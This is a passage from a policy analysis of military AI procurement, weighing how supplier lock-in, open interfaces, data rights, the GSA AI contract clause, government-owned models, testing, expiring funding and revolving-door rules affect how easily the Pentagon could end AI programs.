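Comparing countries that face similar threats but have different industries can help separate the effects of lock-in and rivalry. Britain has promised to buy new technology in months instead of years and to reserve 10 percent of equipment procurement for novel technologies. The European Commission has encouraged governments to direct at least a tenth of their defense spending to European AI and quantum computing firms. Britain and the EU have smaller AI suppliers than the United States but have made similar changes, which suggests that fear of Russia may be enough to prompt them. The comparison is imperfect because Britain is also giving investors a formal role in advising its defense ministry, and American companies sell in Europe. A threatened country with almost no AI industry of its own would be a better test.

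Researchers could also study events that affected suppliers without changing the threat. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in 2026, it removed an important supplier while China's forces stayed the same. The Pentagon kept expanding Maven, so Anthropic was not driving deployment. The case is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because other suppliers were ready to take over.

An analyst could test whether American contracts drive Chinese military AI orders by comparing the dates of those orders with the dates of American contracts and new commercial models. If orders rose only after commercial releases, that would be evidence against procurement as a cause. So many contracts and models appear each year that some dates would match by chance. The analyst would therefore have to focus on unexpected contracts and releases.

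A lasting improvement in relations between the United States and China would be the best test of whether lock-in speeds up deployment or rivalry explains it. If rivalry alone drives deployment, we would expect the Pentagon to cut its military AI programs at about the same rate regardless of supplier. If lock-in matters, we would expect the slowest cuts in programs whose supplier is hard to replace or for which the forces have given up their old methods, even when those programs are no more useful than the others.

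## Which procurement rules would make it easier to stop?

Governments know much more about replacing suppliers than about making weapons programs easy to end. Auditors have studied open interfaces and data rights for decades, but some of the rules that could help a government give up a kind of weapon have not been tried.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What the case for it rests on |
|---|---|---|
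| Open interfaces | Supplier lock-in | Audits, but few measured savings |
| Government rights to data | Supplier lock-in | Audits of programs that lacked them |
| Several suppliers at once | Supplier lock-in | Jet engines and the effort to replace Claude |
| Open-weight models, in-house software | Supplier lock-in | Mostly reasoning, plus small trials |
| Independent testing | Program lock-in | A few cancellations |
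| Funding that expires | Program lock-in | A mixed record outside weapons buying |
| Published costs | Program lock-in | Mostly reasoning |
| Treaty clauses | Program lock-in | Reasoning alone |
| Longer cooling-off periods | Political influence | Statistical studies of hiring |
| Rules for part-time advisers | Political influence | Reasoning alone |

### Open interfaces and data rights

In a modular open system, a weapon's main parts connect through widely used standards, so another firm can supply a better sensor without redesigning the aircraft. Congress required this approach "to the maximum extent practicable" in major programs entering development after January 1, 2019, and later extended the rule to all others.

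GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) examined 20 programs and found that 14 used the approach at least partly. None had formally compared its costs with its benefits. Officials mostly looked at near-term costs and delays, although operating and maintaining a weapon accounts for about 70 percent of its lifetime cost. The Pentagon has since carried out three of GAO's 14 recommendations. In June 2026, a Pentagon representative said the department planned to stop setting these requirements in policy and rely on its leaders to make their expectations clear. The law still applies, but program managers would have fewer written rules to follow.

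Open designs take more engineering at the start, and a public interface may help an enemy find weaknesses. Opening an existing design can cost too much, as Air Force officials concluded about most of the B-52's new radar. The Pentagon therefore has to insist on open interfaces early, when it is often in a hurry. Open interfaces also can't fix a bad product. The Army's headset program reported using an open approach and later changed suppliers, but it still has no operational capability.

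A standard connection is of limited use if only the manufacturer has the repair manual. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) found that Pentagon staff do not always plan for the data rights they need. According to Military Times (2025), the Pentagon lacked the rights needed for the most demanding maintenance on all five systems audited, including the F-35 and the Virginia-class submarine. Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) describes a similar complaint from the Marine Corps' second-ranking officer.

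Contractors have good reason to keep these rights. POGO notes that some bid low on a weapon because they expect to profit from maintaining it. If the government demanded the data, these contractors would probably charge more at the start. *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) describes industry's fear of losing revenue and control of its intellectual property. The House Armed Services Committee nevertheless added a right-to-repair amendment to its defense bill in June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The audits are good evidence that missing data rights make the military dependent, but weaker evidence that buying those rights would save money.

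### The dispute over the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which other federal agencies buy goods and services. In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, it proposed a standard clause for AI contracts. As drafted, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026) would have required suppliers to let agencies export all their data in open formats, complete enough for the data to be rebuilt in another company's system. The government would also have owned any customization made for it.

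The same draft let agencies use AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred systems from refusing tasks because of their suppliers' policies. GSA was trying to end both supplier lock-in and suppliers' power to limit how agencies use AI.

After objections from industry, GSA published a new draft in June that restricted the government's license to the purposes of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower license but said the duties on developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were unworkable. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the company could not answer for models it did not control.

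Palantir and Nvidia had also joined more than 230 companies in a July letter defending open-weight models, partly because such models help users avoid lock-in. Both have a commercial interest in these models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Palantir's platform becomes more valuable when its customers can choose among many models.

GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on October 19. It overrides a supplier's own terms where the two conflict, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It also lets the government suspend a model "at any time", Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. If the government ends a contract because the supplier broke it, the supplier must pay up to 25 percent of the affected order's value toward the cost of removing the system.

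On a $20 million order, that is at most $5 million. If switching to another supplier costs $30 million, the agency still has to pay at least $25 million. If it leaves because a new law bans the use, the supplier is not at fault, so the agency has to pay the full $30 million. The clause gives agencies a clear right to stop but does little to make stopping affordable. It also does not cover the Pentagon's own contracts, including those for Maven.

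If contracts are easy to end, officials can also end them for political reasons. The clause lets officials test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that they could use the phrase to reject suppliers whose content they disliked (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*).

### Do more suppliers make a program harder to end?

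Competition between suppliers makes it easier for a military to switch, but keeping two suppliers means paying twice for development, testing and security approval. In 1984 the Air Force began splitting its orders for fighter engines between Pratt & Whitney and General Electric. The competition brought better warranties and more reliable engines, though analysts disagree about whether it saved money. After blacklisting Anthropic, the Pentagon could turn to several other AI companies. By the official account it replaced Claude within months, although Toh and Mullins think it is still unclear whether the replacements are adequate.

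A second supplier can also create a second constituency for continued spending. General Electric and Rolls-Royce developed an alternative engine for the F-35, and Congress funded it for years after the Pentagon tried to cancel it. Members from Ohio and Indiana, where the companies had plants, were among its strongest supporters. The House voted against the engine in 2011, and the Pentagon ended it that spring. Throughout the dispute, the competing engine makers shared an interest in the F-35 being built, because their engine sales depended on it.

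But more suppliers do not always mean more lobbying. Suppose a program spends $300 million a year. A single supplier with a 20 percent profit margin earns $60 million and would spend $10 million on lobbying to save the program for another year. If competition cuts the margin to 8 percent and three firms share the work equally, each earns $8 million. None of them would pay for the $10 million campaign alone, though they could share the cost through a trade association.

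Having several suppliers could also make a program harder to stop, because members of Congress care about local jobs even when profits are low. Three factories in three states would probably win more votes than one. Software creates few jobs in any one district, so the fall in profits may matter more there. Having several suppliers is therefore less likely to entrench an AI model than a drone, but this conclusion is based on reasoning and one dispute over engines.

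A government could reduce the risk by making different kinds of capability compete for the same funding. If an AI targeting system had to compete with a proposal to hire more human analysts, some people would gain from ending the AI program. Competition among three AI systems would not give anyone that reason to oppose AI programs.

### Who sets the limits if the government owns the AI?

Open-weight models let a military run AI on its own computers, so no company can switch it off. In his Fortune commentary *A retired general's warning*, Robert Dees (2026) argues that the Pentagon needs models it can control and audit, because renting them gives private firms "effective veto power". He suggests several ways to get such models, including having the government build its own. The government would then have to pay for updates and security, and it might have to accept a weaker model than the best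 one it could rent.

Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise, especially in the data systems that feed military AI, and they accept that this will be inefficient at first. Green's Army prototype, a legal database, gives some reason for optimism. He handed it, with plain-English instructions, to a colleague who had not helped build it. If that works for larger systems, the Pentagon could keep software running after its developers leave, though a targeting platform in wartime is much harder to maintain than a legal database.

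Government ownership also removes any limits that a supplier would have set. Anthropic could refuse two uses of Claude because the Pentagon needed its permission, but the government needs nobody's permission to use a model on its own servers. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, considers this an advantage because he does not think one private company should set the military's rules. Elected governments have a better claim than companies to make these decisions, but they can also drop limits that the public would want.

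The loss may be small, because officials can already turn to another supplier when one refuses. The loss would matter more if only one company had a good enough model, or if suppliers agreed to refuse the same use.

Any lasting limits on government-owned AI would have to come from law. Toh and Ayoub propose that Congress specify and ban the autonomous weapons that fail the Pentagon's standard of human judgment. They would also restrict the exception that lets officials skip senior review for "urgent military need". Such a law would bind the Pentagon no matter which company built the model, though Congress could repeal it or fail to enforce it.

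Government ownership doesn't eliminate the constituency for continuing a weapons program either. The directors of the government's nuclear weapons laboratories fought test bans, though Nixon met little resistance when he closed the government's biological weapons plants.

### Making a capability easier to give up

Independent tests before production give officials a reason to stop while stopping is still cheap. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun, after it performed poorly in tests. The Army had already received dozens, so earlier testing would have saved more money. But test results don't always stop a program. F-35 production continued for years while tests kept finding faults.

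Tests can also reveal weaknesses in military AI. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in nearly perfect conditions and 30 percent of the time in snow, while soldiers managed 84 percent. Newer models may do much better, so the Pentagon would have to test each major version again. It has relied on Scale AI, one of its suppliers of language models, to develop a framework for testing such models. Toh and Ayoub instead want a larger independent test office and contracts that give the military enough data to audit what it buys. Even with those changes, tests would do little for arms control if the weapon worked well.

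If a program's funding expires on a set date, its supporters have to win a vote to keep it. The Pentagon's fast-track programs already have a five-year limit, but they can move to another buying process afterward. Surveillance law is a better test of whether deadlines end programs. Congress renewed Section 702, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications, in 2012, 2018 and 2024, but it let another surveillance power, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, lapse in 2020. This suggests that deadlines can end a program, but not reliably.

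Even a small chance of ending a program at each review adds up over time. If Congress reviewed a program every three years and had a 10 percent chance of ending it each time, the program would have about a one-in-three chance of ending within 12 years. But suppliers would also know exactly when to lobby, because each review would have a deadline.

Publishing costs would help outsiders judge whether a program was still worth its price. Toh and Ayoub want suppliers to certify their costs on contracts above $750,000 instead of $10 million, which would help officials negotiate but would not by itself inform the public. Publishing the estimated cost of leaving each major AI system would be more useful for judging lock-in. Secrecy rules would limit what the Pentagon could publish, and information alone may change little. Sentinel survived its Nunn-McCurdy review even though its overrun was public.

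No published military AI contract is known to specify what would happen if a treaty banned one of its uses. Standard US contracts let the government terminate for its own convenience if it pays for the work done, and multiyear contracts can also cap the payment for cancellation. A contract clause covering treaty bans could build on these terms by requiring the supplier to disable the banned function, keep the permitted ones running at a lower price and accept a fixed payment.

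Suppose a treaty ban would cost a supplier $20 million in profit a year for five years. Promising the supplier $60 million if the ban took effect would reduce its loss from $100 million to $40 million and give it less reason to fight the treaty. If the chance of a ban was 5 percent, the promise would cost taxpayers $3 million on average. Presidents have often won support for treaties by promising new weapons, so cash could be a better bargain. But it would not win over officers who wanted to keep the capability.

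To keep that choice open, a military also has to remember how to work without the system. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly in case GPS failed. Regular exercises without AI would serve a similar purpose, and commanders would have another reason to want them because an enemy might jam or hack the software. The exercises would require extra staff and training time. No study has shown that they make programs easier to cancel, but the Pentagon's past cancellations are consistent with the idea, since the forces usually had something else to use.

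### Limiting suppliers' influence

The best evidence for longer cooling-off periods comes from Emery and Faccio, who found that firms gained contracts from hiring recent officials but not from hiring people who had left government more than two years earlier. Extending the existing one-year bans to two years could remove much of the advantage. But it would make government jobs less attractive to people with AI skills, and firms might find other ways to get the information that former officials provide.

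Such a rule would not affect people who move from industry into government. Toh and Ayoub list eight senior appointees in the second Trump administration who came from defense technology or investment firms, including General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former venture partner at Shield Capital. A different rule could keep such people out of decisions about a whole class of products, not just their old employer's. But an Army under secretary who could take no part in decisions about drones would have trouble doing the job.

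The government could require part-time advisers to sell related investments or disclose them alongside their advice. Disclosure would cost less and drive away fewer experts, but it would leave the conflict in place. Toh and Ayoub also propose conflict-of-interest rules for major political donors. Federal law already bars contractors from donating directly to candidates in federal elections, but their executives and investors can still give. Nobody has measured how these changes would affect military AI spending, but research on the revolving door suggests that they would mainly change which firms win contracts.

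### What an easy exit costs

Slower buying could leave soldiers with worse weapons. Dees argues that AI competition unfolds over weeks and that any constraint gives rivals an opportunity. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee blames slow procurement and limited industrial capacity for gaps in American defenses. The committee says that progress depends on "steady, predictable, and consistent funding increases", which is the opposite of money that expires.

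Making it easy for the government to stop buying can also discourage investment. Suppose a factory costs $100 million to build and, with guaranteed orders, would earn $30 million a year for five years, or $150 million in total. If there were a 25 percent chance after each year that the government would stop buying for good, the firm could expect only about $92 million, so it would not build the factory unless the government paid more. A promise to cover part of the firm's losses could solve this problem, but it would also make stopping more expensive.

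The argument for protecting suppliers against cancellation is strongest for missiles, because a missile factory has few other uses. An AI company needs less protection because it can sell the same model to millions of civilians if the Pentagon leaves. Drone makers fall somewhere in between. The Pentagon could therefore offer long guarantees for munitions and keep its AI contracts short without giving AI companies much reason to stop investing.
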